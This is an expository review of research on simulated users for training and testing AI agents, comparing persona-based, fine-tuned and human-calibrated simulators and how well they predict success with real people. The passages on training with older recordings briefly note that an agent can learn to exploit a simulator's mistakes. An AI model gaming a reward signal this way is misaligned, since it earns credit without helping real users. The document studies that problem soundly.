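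A simulated customer can sound human and still test an agent poorly, for example by accepting the wrong jacket. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by introducing ten faults into simulated users working with agents on websites, games and documents. Some users pursued a different goal, some forgot their requirements, and some approved broken work. The researchers then checked whether existing measures gave the faulty users lower scores.

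The Sim2Real index, whose categories Chopra and colleagues adapted for their 19 features, did not reliably detect any of the ten faults. Ending conversations too early even raised some of Zhou and colleagues' own behaviour measures, because their simulated users had been talking for longer than real ones. Zhou and colleagues did not test the Persona Policies scores, but word counts and patterns are unlikely to show that a customer has asked for the wrong product. Their own set of measures detected all ten faults by also comparing each simulated user's goals and requirements with those of the real user it represented.

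### Training agents on the new conversations

Chopra and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to teach a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters to imitate the agent's side of successful conversations. One version learned only from conversations with the default simulator, and the other from a mixture of those and Persona Policies conversations. Both had the same amount of data and number of training steps. The comparison shows whether varied examples help, but not whether they prevent simulator collapse during reinforcement learning, because an agent trained this way doesn't experiment to find out what earns reward from the simulator.

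The first test used four difficult kinds of simulated customer from another project: skeptical, incoherent, impatient and confused. On retail tasks, average success rose from 21.3% to 25.0%, a relative gain of 17%. With 40 test tasks and four kinds of customer, this is equivalent to 40 successes out of 160 instead of 34, and five of the extra six came from the confused customers. On retail and airline tasks combined, success rose from 31.7% to 34.1%, a relative gain of 8%.

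### The live study

The researchers then recruited 36 people to play customers in 30 retail and airline tasks. The participants did not know which agent they were talking to. They completed 239 chats, 116 with the agent trained only on the default simulator and 123 with the other.

| Measure | Default simulator only | With Persona Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| Participant thought the task was complete | 56.0% | 62.6% |
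| Participant reported unwanted actions | 18.6% | 10.2% |
| Average number of turns | 13.5 | 15.2 |

The paper reports a 23% relative gain in task success, which is an absolute gain of 6.9 percentage points. Treating the chats as independent gives a standard error of 6.1 points and a 95% confidence interval of about −5 to +19, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence on unwanted actions is stronger, but the reduction of 8.4 points is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Both calculations understate the uncertainty because each participant held several chats.

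Chopra and colleagues also compare the agents within each task. This gives an odds ratio of 2.06, meaning that the odds of success (successes divided by failures) were about twice as high for the agent trained with Persona Policies. The overall success rates give an odds ratio of only 1.37. Comparing within tasks corrects for one agent having been given easier tasks, but with 239 chats across 30 tasks, each agent had only about four chats per task. The paper gives no confidence interval or significance test for the odds ratio. Detecting a true difference between 29.5% and 36.4% four times out of five would take about 720 independent chats per agent, six times as many as in the study.

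The design may also have favoured the agent trained with Persona Policies. At each turn, participants could see two cards, one suggesting a cooperative reply and the other a reply that questioned, doubted or withheld something. They wrote their own replies and could ignore the cards, but the cards encouraged the kind of resistance this agent had met in training. Customers without cards might resist less often or in other ways.

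Even a clear gain would not show whether variety or realism caused it, because the Persona Policies conversations had more of both. Training a third agent on conversations with the simple list of ten personas would have helped separate the two effects. The study does provide some direct evidence from people, which most work on varied personas lacks.

### Users who ramble, lose patience or ask for the impossible

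Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) chose the difficult behaviours by hand in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*. They drew four from marketing research and real chatbot conversations: asking for services the agent cannot provide, going off topic, losing patience, and sending incomplete messages. A separate component tracks which details the user has given and makes sure the agent eventually receives all the necessary ones, so a failure can't be due to information the user never supplied.

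As with the list of personas, describing the behaviour in a prompt had a limited effect. When a prompt asked the simulated user to go off topic and send incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini's success on MultiWOZ booking tasks fell from 93.5% to 87.6%. When separate components produced the same behaviours, it fell from 92.7% to 76.1%. Of the four behaviours, going off topic did the most harm, lowering success by an average of 29% in relative terms across five models and two benchmarks. Impatient users made the agents apologise more, which used up some of the agents' limited steps.

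Shim and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model to imitate successful conversations. Training on cooperative users alone gave an average success rate of 78.8% across cooperative users and the four difficult types. Training on equal shares of the difficult types raised the average to 86.9%. Success with users who asked for unavailable services rose from 61.2% to 85.7%, and success with cooperative users did not fall. The same simulator produced the training and test conversations, so these gains may not carry over to people.

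### Users whose information never arrives

Reinforcement learning has been harder to get working with less informative users. *Not Every User Says It All* tested this with GRPO by replacing sentences in a cooperative simulated user's full replies with an "inaudible" marker before the agent saw them. This isolates the effect of missing information, though real people who withhold a detail leave no such marker.

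When each sentence had a 40% chance of deletion, policies trained with fully informative users lost 10.9 to 12.7 percentage points in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and 6.9 points in the fourth, where the results were noisier. Training with less informative users did not reliably recover these losses. On τ²-bench retail tasks, the larger model's success rate with these users was 39.2% after such training and 41.2% after training with fully informative users. Mixing different deletion rates or raising the rate gradually gave no gain beyond the variation between training runs.

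One reason may be that the agents did not know which missing details mattered. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agent ask questions roughly five times as often after a deletion, but barely changed its success rate. GRPO also gives every message in a conversation the same credit, so a pointless repeated search in a successful conversation gets as much credit as a useful question.

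A modified algorithm, STAGPO, makes the agent write a private note before each action about what the task needs, what is missing and how it is trying to get it. The algorithm finds points in different conversations where the notes describe the same situation, then gives more credit to the actions that led to better results from those points. On ToolWOZ, a set of booking tasks, this raised the smaller model's success with less informative users from 72.0% to 76.8%, and the larger model's from 74.8% to 81.5%. Writing the notes without using them to assign credit did not help. The larger model did almost as well, at 80.8%, when trained with STAGPO and fully informative users, so the learning method mattered more here than the choice of users.

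Shim and colleagues' success with imitation is consistent with these results, because their training examples showed the agent how to complete each task and their users eventually supplied every necessary detail. When sentences were deleted, the agent had to discover a good response by trial and error, and the information could be lost permanently.

The STAGPO tests involved no human participants. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trained an assistant with simulated impatient users, and some of what the assistant learned carried over to real people. However, participants answered fewer questions with the trained assistant, a pattern that the simulator's simple rule for impatience was not designed to capture. The researchers suspect that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough. If so, a realistic simulated user's patience should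 depend on how much important information the user still has to give.

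## One simulator trained on human messages against several role-playing ones

Personas change a simulator's instructions, but the underlying model was still trained to be an assistant. A developer can instead train one simulator on real users' messages, then train the agent with it. Behaviour cloning in Overcooked applied the same idea to players' movements. Suh and colleagues compared one such conversational simulator with three role-playing ones, using the same starting assistant, judges and learning algorithm.

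### Four simulators built from one model

All four simulators used the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Three of them were role-playing simulators, each more realistic than the last:

- **Basic role-play.** The model receives the user's goal, with instructions to make little effort, start vaguely and make occasional mistakes. It writes all the user's messages.
- **Real opening.** The first message comes from a real conversation, and the model writes the rest.
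- **Real opening and personas.** Each conversation also uses either the standard instructions or a variant, chosen at random. The variants describe users who go off topic or ask for impossible things, are in a hurry, or type carelessly.

Suh and colleagues built the fourth simulator by fine-tuning the model on 268,636 English WildChat conversations between people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Another model summarised the user's goal in each conversation, and the simulator learned to predict the user's messages from that goal and the conversation so far. It also learned when users end a conversation, which the role-playing simulators almost never did. During assistant training it started from real opening messages, so the fairest comparisons are with the two role-playing simulators that did the same.

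Each simulator was used to train a separate copy of a 3-billion-parameter assistant, over roughly 100,000 conversations. All conversations in a GRPO group used the same persona, because otherwise the assistant could have scored below average just for meeting an impatient user.

### Results on real requests

The first test used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of training. The assistant wrote the final reply in each conversation, and three language models checked it against a list of about 11 requirements. None of the three had judged the training conversations. An assistant won if its reply met more requirements than its rival's, and a tie counted as half a win.

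| Simulator used in training | Wins over the untrained assistant | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% |
| Basic role-play | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Real opening | 59.9% | 56.6% |
| Real opening and personas | 61.3% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 68.4% | 61.5% |

In direct comparisons, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat the persona-trained one 58.5% of the time. The persona-trained assistant beat the one trained with real openings alone 51.0% of the time. The 95% confidence intervals for these win rates extend about 2.7 points each way, so the personas made no detectable difference on this test.

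The fine-tuned simulator's advantage over basic role-play was largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with it met 12.9 percentage points more of the requirements. The difference was not significant in mathematics or coding. Training with a more realistic user seems to have improved how the assistant responds to people but not its ability to solve problems.

Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant of this size with each simulator, so the intervals do not include the variation between training runs. But when they repeated the experiment with a smaller assistant, the four simulators ranked in the same order, with win rates of 54.9%, 57.9%, 60.2% and 67.0%.

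They also trained an assistant without any simulator. It received real conversations up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply, which the judges scored. This assistant beat the untrained one 67.9% of the time and was level with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator, winning 49.3% of the time (plus or minus 2.8 points). This method has an advantage on WildBench, which tests exactly what the assistant practised. Even so, much of the gain on WildBench seems to come from practising on messages real people wrote, which a developer can do without a simulator.

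### Larger simulators

A more capable model did not make a better role-playing simulator. Suh and colleagues rebuilt the persona simulator with the newer Qwen3 models and trained an assistant with each version. The assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter simulator beat the untrained assistant 60.0% of the time, and the one trained with the 32-billion-parameter simulator did so 63.3% of the time. In direct comparisons, neither differed significantly from the assistant trained with the original persona simulator.

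Win rates were 67.9% with a fine-tuned simulator of 7 billion parameters, 68.4% with 14 billion and 75.0% with 32 billion. The researchers suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a typical user, while a larger fine-tuned model learns more from the human messages.

The simulators' prediction error does not fully explain this pattern. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell from 4.85 to 4.22 between the two smaller fine-tuned simulators, but the assistants trained with them were about equally good. It fell less between the two larger ones, from 4.22 to 4.01, yet the assistant trained with the largest simulator won 56.8% of its comparisons with the assistant trained with the next largest. There was only one training run for each size, so some of this may be chance.

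### Every assistant with every simulator

Suh and colleagues then paired each assistant with each simulator, including a held-out one fine-tuned on later WildChat conversations in which most people used GPT-4o or GPT-4.1-mini. The two judges from training scored the conversations, this time on a scale of 0 to 100. Each column shows one assistant, named after the simulator it trained with.

| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Basic role-play | Real opening | Personas | Fine-tuned |
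|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real opening | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Held-out fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator has the highest score in every row, even with role-playing simulators it wasn't trained with. The other assistants nearly match it with role-playing users but trail it by more with fine-tuned ones. With the held-out simulator, it scored 82.8, and the next-best assistant in the table, the persona-trained one, scored 76.8.

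With both fine-tuned simulators, the persona-trained assistant scored 2.1 points higher than the one trained with real openings alone. Variety therefore had some benefit that did not show up in the WildBench comparison.

The six-point lead in the last row needs some caution, because the held-out simulator learned the same way as the one used for training, from users of the same service. The assistant trained without a simulator scored 80.9 in this test, so practice on real messages alone closed about two-thirds of the gap. The remaining 1.9 points are better evidence for the fine-tuned simulator itself, which lets the assistant practise whole conversations. The lead of the assistant trained with this simulator over the one trained with real openings also grew as conversations with the simulator became longer.

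### What people preferred

The 283 people in the study worked on a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. They took at least five turns, each time choosing the better of two assistants' replies and continuing from it. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned over untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
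| Fine-tuned over basic role-play | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |
| Basic role-play over untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator therefore also did better with real people, although its win rate was about ten points lower than on WildBench. Participants often described this assistant as personal and attentive to context, and the one trained with basic role-play as thorough but stiff. The result for basic role-play is consistent with no gain or a small one, since the interval extends almost to that assistant's 55.4% on WildBench.

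All the tasks involved writing, where the fine-tuned simulator had also helped most on WildBench, so the gain may be smaller on other kinds of task. The two assistants also shared one conversation, and each had to continue from earlier replies that were partly the other's. The study therefore compared their next replies, not how well either would manage a whole conversation.

The study does not show that realism matters more than variety in general. The persona-trained assistant, the strongest of those trained with role-play, was never tested with people, and nobody trained an assistant with an ensemble of simulators. The persona simulator also provided only mild variety, since it was one model following a few handwritten instructions. The evolved personas in Persona Policies resembled real users more closely and might have trained a better assistant. Yu and colleagues found that training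 with varied simulators also improved results with people, but on other tasks, so comparing the two human studies cannot show whether realism or variety helps more.

### Human messages as a source of variety

Learning from many people's messages can also make a simulator more varied. Let *u* be the user's next message, *c* the conversation so far and *z* the kind of person writing. Across all users, the probability of a message is

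*p*(*u*|*c*) = Σ *p*(*z*|*c*) *p*(*u*|*c*, *z*),

where the sum runs over all kinds of person. Fine-tuning adjusts the simulator to minimise the average of −ln *q*(*u*|*c*) over the recorded messages, where *q* is the probability that the simulator gives to what the person really wrote. The average is lowest when *q* equals *p*, so the simulator is pushed towards reproducing the whole mixture.

Suppose half of the recorded users are quick and half are wary, and each person's first message reveals which kind they are. If the simulator plays a quick user with probability *s*, the choice of user type contributes −½ ln *s* − ½ ln(1 − *s*) to its average loss. This is 0.69 for an even split and 1.52 if the simulator plays a quick user 95% of the time, and it grows without limit as the simulator stops playing wary users. If 95% of the recorded users were quick, the best *s* would be 95%. Fitting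 human messages therefore encourages as much variety as the recordings contain, while an entropy bonus encourages more variety regardless of how people behave.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) make this argument about pretrained language models, which learn from human text with the same kind of loss, and argue that later training as an assistant narrows the mixture to a single voice. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, they tested this by having pretrained models and their assistant versions continue real conversations. One of their measures, MAUVE, penalises a model both for missing kinds of message that people write and for producing kinds that they don't. A score of 1 means that the model's messages are statistically indistinguishable from people's. Pretrained models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on Reddit discussions and two collections of chatbot conversations,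 and the assistant versions scored much lower.

In one example, a travel adviser greets a user and asks how they are. The person and the pretrained model both answer that they are fine, while the assistant version immediately asks for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. In this task, the assistant versions expressed three to seven times as many preferences per message as people did, so an agent that trains with such a user gets little practice at asking questions.

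Pretrained models sometimes write messages that are off topic or don't fit what the user wants. Kang and colleagues therefore had a pretrained model write several candidate messages and an assistant model choose one without rewriting it. This method kept nearly all the variety of the pretrained model's messages, but Kang and colleagues did not use it to train agents.

These results suggest that the fine-tuned simulator in the experiment by Suh and colleagues was both more faithful and more varied than the role-playing ones. The experiment did not separate the effects of faithfulness and variety. One way to do so would be to train another assistant with the same simulator at a very low temperature, which would remove most of the variety. Suh and colleagues ran the simulator at a temperature of 0.7 and excluded the least likely words, so the assistant was trained on somewhat less variety than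 the simulator had learned.

### MIMESIS: human messages, reasons and difficult behaviour

Phan and colleagues combined human data with deliberate practice at difficult behaviour. They trained their simulator, MIMESIS, in three stages:

1. The model learned to predict the next human message from 21.2 million examples in 62 collections of conversations.
2. It learned from 2,155 conversations in which people had also recorded why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. From then on, it wrote a private thought before each message, which the agent could not see.
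3. Reinforcement learning improved it on 24 simulation tasks, one of which rewarded it for acting out 13 patterns of user behaviour.

A language model had identified these patterns in the conversations from the second stage. The most common is judging an answer by a standard the user never stated (40.7% of the cases found). Others include adding requirements after the assistant has made progress (13.4%), refusing to answer the assistant's questions (11.1%), giving contradictory statements, and dropping a request halfway.

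To practise them, the simulator played customers in conversations with a fixed support agent. It acted out one assigned pattern in two-thirds of the examples and behaved neutrally in the rest. A language model judged each conversation, and the reward was

*r* = (2*e* + 1.5*t* + *n* + 0.5*k*)/5,

where *e* measures whether the behaviour appeared, *t* whether it came at a suitable moment, *n* how natural it was and *k* how well it fitted the facts of the task. The reward was halved if the simulated customer described the behaviour instead of showing it, for example by announcing that it was frustrated. The first two scores carry 70% of the weight, so this stage mainly teaches the simulator to produce an assigned behaviour at the right time. The frequencies in the human conversations did not determine how often it practised each pattern.

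The practice made the simulator more like people on three existing measures. For example, its score rose from 73.9 to 80.2 on an index of how closely simulated τ-bench customers match real ones. Phan and colleagues did not train an agent with the version that skipped the practice, so they do not show whether the 13 patterns helped agents or whether the human data alone would have been enough.

### Agents trained with MIMESIS

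To test MIMESIS as a trainer, Phan and colleagues froze it and used the same algorithm to train two agents, one with MIMESIS as the user and one with GPT-5.5. They then tested both agents in eight environments, three of them new to the agents, with nine language models not used in training playing the user. The MIMESIS-trained agent scored higher overall with all nine, by margins ranging from 1.5 points with Claude Opus 5 to 4.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lead averaged 3.4 points across the five general-purpose models and also across the four built as simulators.

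The gains from a more realistic user were much less even across environments. The average score over the nine test users rose from 6.3 to 20.5 in FunctionGym and from 14.1 to 15.6 in the customer-service tasks from τ-bench, but stayed at 26.8 in TurtleGym.

Claude Opus 5, one of the test users, refused to play the user in the persuasion environment, so every agent scored zero there. This may partly explain why the lead was smallest with that model.

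All nine test users were language models, and Phan and colleagues state that transfer to human users remains untested. Their result covers more tasks and more unfamiliar users than Suh and colleagues' comparison of simulators, but it is weaker evidence about people because the test users were not human and may share habits.

A simulator trained on human messages can also be unrealistic in some conversations. In one retail task, the customer is reluctant to share personal information. The real person asked why the agent needed a name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave them immediately. The larger version of MIMESIS, which was used to train agents, kept refusing and finally asked for a transfer. An agent that often met such customers might learn that explaining the request is pointless.

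After a training conversation, another model can read the simulated user's private thoughts about each reply and write the agent a short coaching note. The algorithm then reinforces the words in the agent's reply that the note would have made it more likely to choose. This raised the average score with the nine test users from 29.5 to 31.1 without any change to the simulator.

### Old recordings and new agents

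The main objection to fine-tuned simulators is that they learn from recordings of people responding to older assistants. As training changes the agent, its conversations reach situations that the recordings do not cover, where the simulator may respond unrealistically and the agent can learn to exploit its mistakes. Suh and colleagues raise this problem themselves. Their assistant scored well with the held-out simulator, which had learned from users of newer assistants. That is some reassurance, but it does not show how people would respond to the trained assistant throughout a conversation.

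Like I-SEE, they suggest keeping the simulated stretches short, in this case by starting them from later points in real conversations. If the simulated part is too short, however, the agent cannot learn that a question asked now will help several turns later. Another option is to collect new conversations between people and the improved agent and retrain the simulator on them, which brings back some of the cost simulation was meant to avoid.

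A second problem arises when the simulator receives a label that describes the whole recorded conversation. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user labelled as frustrated. If the old agent's poor answers caused the frustration, a simulator given this label may write angry messages even when a new agent answers perfectly. The label gives the simulator, from the start of the new conversation, information about what the old agent did later in the recorded one.

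In their numerical example, a shop assistant can recommend one of two items. Users buy the good item 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. The old agent recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. Developers label each recorded conversation "bought" or "left" and train a simulator to behave according to the label it is given. They then give the simulator each label as often as it appeared in the recordings.

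| Agent's recommendation | Real users who buy | Simulated users who buy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the good item | 80% | 50% |
| Each item half the time | 50% | 50% |
| Always the bad item | 20% | 50% |

The simulator is accurate for the old agent and wrong for the other two. Tennenholtz and colleagues are concerned with testing agents, but the effect on training would be worse. All three policies earn the same reward, so the reward would not teach the agent to prefer the good item.

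The errors can also grow with each turn. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove a lower bound on the variance of a measure of the mismatch between real and simulated users. Under certain conditions, the variance after *T* turns is at least (1 + η)^*T* − 1, where η is the smallest mismatch added per turn. With η = 0.4, the bound is about 1 after two turns and 6.5 after six.

They propose three remedies:

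- Use only labels that describe the user before the conversation, such as having little patience. Whether the user becomes frustrated then depends on the agent.
- Have the simulator write down the user's current state at every turn, based only on what has happened so far.
- Tell the simulator about the agent it is talking to, for example by including the agent's instructions.

They tested the last two on recorded conversations between people shopping for shoes and assistants with different styles. The simulators learned from conversations with nine assistants and then talked to four new ones. The table gives the variance in how much simulated users wrote per conversation, divided by the variance for real users, so a value of 1 means the variances are equal.

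| Information given to the simulator | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 or more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label from the whole conversation | 1.76 | 3.52 | 7.19 |
| The same label and the agent's instructions | 1.28 | 1.35 | 2.14 |
| State updated at each turn | 1.14 | 1.29 | 1.44 |
| Updated state and the agent's instructions | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.07 |

With a very terse new assistant, real users wrote 11.7 words per message. The simulator with the fixed label wrote 25.4, and the one with both remedies wrote 11.8. The remedies can therefore keep a simulator realistic when the agent's style changes, but the developer has less control and cannot guarantee that a particular simulated user will end up frustrated.

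The third remedy is harder to use during reinforcement learning. Training changes the agent's network while its written instructions may stay the same, so the simulator could not use those instructions to account for the agent's new behaviour. Tennenholtz and colleagues suggest a short summary of the agent's observed behaviour for cases where the instructions are hidden. During training, the developer would have to keep updating that summary.

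A simulator that receives no label avoids the second problem. Suh and colleagues' simulator does receive a label, because its summary of each user's goal came from the complete conversation. Most goals probably exist before the conversation begins, which limits the bias. But if the assistant in the original conversation offered a table and the user then asked for a longer one, the summary might say that the user wanted a long table, and the simulated user would ask for one whatever the new assistant offered. MIMESIS is less exposed to this bias because it writes a new private thought at every turn, much like the second remedy. It can still meet situations that its human data never covered.

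## Can tests on unseen simulators stand in for tests on people?

Most evidence that trained agents generalise comes from tests on held-out simulators, such as the nine language models that played users in the MIMESIS tests and the simulator that Suh and colleagues kept for testing. These tests are informative only if an agent that does better with unfamiliar simulators also does better with people. Several research groups have examined this by giving simulated users and real people the same tasks.

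### Ranking assistants with simulated users

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations between 107 paid participants and nine language-model assistants. In 450 of them, the assistant tutored the person in mathematics, and in 459 it helped them write a document. Each person then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user with the same assistants, and used GPT-4o again to rate those conversations.

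To compare the two sets of ratings, they divided the conversations into 27 groups, one for each combination of an assistant and a difficulty level or type of document. They calculated Spearman's correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. It is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

With a simple role-playing prompt, the correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding user profiles raised it to 0.77 and 0.70. A language model wrote each profile from a real conversation, describing traits such as the length of the user's messages and how they gave feedback. The best tutoring profiles covered only the user's interaction style, while the best document profiles also covered the user's writing style and preferences. A tutoring conversation cost 9 cents with a simulated user given a profile, compared with $5.33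 with a person.

A rank correlation would not change if every simulated rating were two points too high. It can also be high because a few assistants are much worse than the others. In document writing, people rated all the assistants similarly except the two Phi-3 models, so much of the 0.70 correlation may come from identifying those two as worse. A developer comparing two versions of one agent has to detect much smaller differences.

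The profiles may also make the simulator look more accurate than it is. Dou and colleagues took each profile from a conversation with the same assistant that the simulated user then talked to. A profile could therefore include confusion that the assistant had caused, as could the whole-conversation labels that Tennenholtz and colleagues warn about. The correlation could be lower for an assistant that no person has used yet.

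### How far simulated success departs from human success

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on the same 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They all used the same agent, built on GPT-5.2, and three people attempted each task. The paper's User-Sim Index is the average of six scores, each from 0 to 100. Four cover the categories of behaviour that Chopra and colleagues adapted for Persona Policies: communication style, information pattern, clarification and error reaction. The fifth, outcome calibration, compares the agent's success rate with simulated users to its success rate with real users, and the sixth compares the two groups' answers to a survey about the agent.

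For each feature in the four behavioural categories, the score is

100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

where *M* is the simulator's average and *H* is the human average. For example, 29% of people's messages contained three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 100 × 2/30, or about 7. Because the formula compares averages, a simulator whose users all behaved like the average person would score 100. The index therefore says little about whether simulated users are as varied as real ones.

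To measure outcome calibration, the researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and took the absolute difference between human and simulated success rates in each band. The average of these differences, weighted by the number of tasks in each band, is called the expected calibration error. An overestimate on easy tasks can't cancel an underestimate on hard ones, as it could in a comparison of overall success rates.

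The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on the index, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated users. Most general-purpose models made the agent look better than it was with people. Four models specialised in imitating people made it look worse, which Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute to difficulty following the task instructions.

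How closely a simulator resembled people was largely unrelated to how well it predicted success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60.3 on the index of resemblance to people, the fourth-lowest of the 31 simulators, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as the error between groups of people. GPT-5.1 scored much higher on the index, at 73.5, but had a calibration error of 17.2 points. A prompt asking GPT-5-mini to behave more like a person made it less polite, as intended, but also made it express uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

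Newer simulators can match people closely on one dimension. An 8-billion-parameter model from *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), trained on 21.4 million recorded interactions, scored 93.2 for error reaction, compared with 93.5 for real users. However, this score counts certain kinds of words and phrases whether or not the agent has just made an error, so it does not show that the model would predict an agent's success.

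The definition of success also matters. τ-bench passes a conversation if the final database is correct, but people judged 70.6% of the failing conversations successful and 33% of the passing ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. People can miss database errors, so their judgement is not always better. But even a simulator that perfectly predicted the automatic score would reveal little about whether users were satisfied.

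### Averages that hide errors

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the model playing the user raised a GPT-4o agent's success rate on 115 retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%. They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to try 18 of the tasks, three at each of six difficulty levels. The levels ranged from tasks the agent failed in all five simulated attempts to tasks it always completed, so its average simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was 50%.

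With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. This was within 5 points of its overall success rate in simulation, but the calibration error was 15.1. On tasks that had always failed in simulation, the agent succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks with 60% simulated success, it succeeded with 39.0%. Some of this mismatch is due to chance, because a task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time.

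The errors also differed between groups. The table shows success rates for speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Dialect | Age 18–34 | Age 35–54 | Age 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% |
| AAVE | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% |

The gap between dialects remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The simulator was least accurate for AAVE speakers, the group the agent served worst, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the others. Differences between countries were smaller and not significant.

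Conversations with simulated users also failed for different reasons than conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and attributed 49% of the simulated failures to the agent alone, compared with 24% of the human ones. In the human conversations, the user was the most common source of failure, often because they misunderstood something or completed only part of the task. A developer who studied only simulated failures might overlook the need to help users avoid such mistakes.

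### Which measures predict a useful test

Kantharuban and Mueller (*CUEing User Simulators*, 2026) tested whether humanlike simulators produce humanlike results. They took 483 of the human conversations that Zhou, Sun and colleagues had collected, then ran simulated users on the same tasks with an agent also built on GPT-5.2. Their method, CUE, summarises a recorded conversation as a list of numbers, then converts them into written instructions for a simulator. RealUserSim, a rival method, has a language model write a profile directly from the conversation.

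The table shows the results with two models playing the user. The human-likeness score comes from the kind of classifier used in Persona Policies. This favours the Persona Policies method, because its search was designed to raise the same score.

| Instructions for the simulator | Human-likeness, GPT-5.4 Mini | Agent's success, GPT-5.4 Mini | Human-likeness, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Agent's success, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite |
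|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | – | 70% | – | 40% |
| Persona Policies | 0.67 | 39% | 0.89 | 27% |
| RealUserSim | 0.19 | 50% | 0.28 | 29% |
| CUE | 0.53 | 70% | 0.57 | 73% |

The agent succeeded 61% of the time with real people. Persona Policies had the highest human-likeness with both Gemini and GPT, but its success rates were far too low. With Gemini, its simulated users caused 88% of the failures, compared with 21% for real users. A simulator with no persona came closer to the human success rate than Persona Policies did with Gemini, GPT and a third model, Llama 3.1 8B. CUE was the most accurate simulator with Gemini. It was about as accurate as the no-persona simulator with GPT and less accurate with Llama.

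Difficult personas may still be useful for training, since an agent can learn from users who are harder to help than real ones. But its success rate with them is a poor estimate of its success rate with people. Kantharuban and Mueller recommend measuring agreement on outcomes directly, but acknowledge that they did not test whether doing so ranks agents correctly.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, who planted ten faults in simulated users, did test agent rankings. They had six simulators without planted faults re-enact 351 real sessions. The first score in the table measures whether nine agents ranked in the same order with simulated users as with real ones. The second compares the overall behaviour of simulated and real users. The third measures whether each simulated user kept the goals, requirements and personality of the real user it represented.

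| Simulator | Agent ranking | Overall behaviour | Individual users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 |

The SimulatorArena simulator ranked 30 of the 36 possible pairs of agents in the same order as real users' reactions did, and the Sonnet 5 simulator matched that order for 26. Guessing would match 18 on average. Similarity to real users' overall behaviour was a poor guide to ranking accuracy, because the two simulators that tied for second place on similarity ranked the agents worst. MIMESIS was at a disadvantage because it received only a goal and the agent's text, and could not inspect the agent's files. One language model labelled both the real and simulated reactions,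 so any bias in its labels could have made the rankings look more alike.

One re-enactment shows how a simulator can fail to distinguish agents. A user had asked for a name, logo, description and banner for a video channel. One agent produced image files for the logo and banner, while another only wrote prompts for making them elsewhere. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

A similar problem arose when a planted fault made simulated users favour a particular agent. None of the four existing sets of measures, including SimulatorArena's, detected the fault, but comparing the resulting agent ranking with the real one did. Developers therefore need to test whether a simulator ranks agents correctly, as well as whether its messages seem human.

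### Nine simulators with the same blind spot

A simulator that is too easy can still rank two agents correctly if it inflates both success rates equally. If two agents succeed with 60% and 65% of people and a simulator adds 14 points to each, the 5-point difference remains. Equal inflation is less likely when one agent has trained against simulators, because only that agent has adapted to simulated users. The ranking comparisons in this section used existing assistants and agents, so they do not show how accurately a simulator ranks an agent that has trained against a similar simulator.

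Testing with more simulators helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose training has taught an agent to write long replies, which real users skim but simulated users read in full. The trained agent could then score better with every simulator, even though it would not with people.

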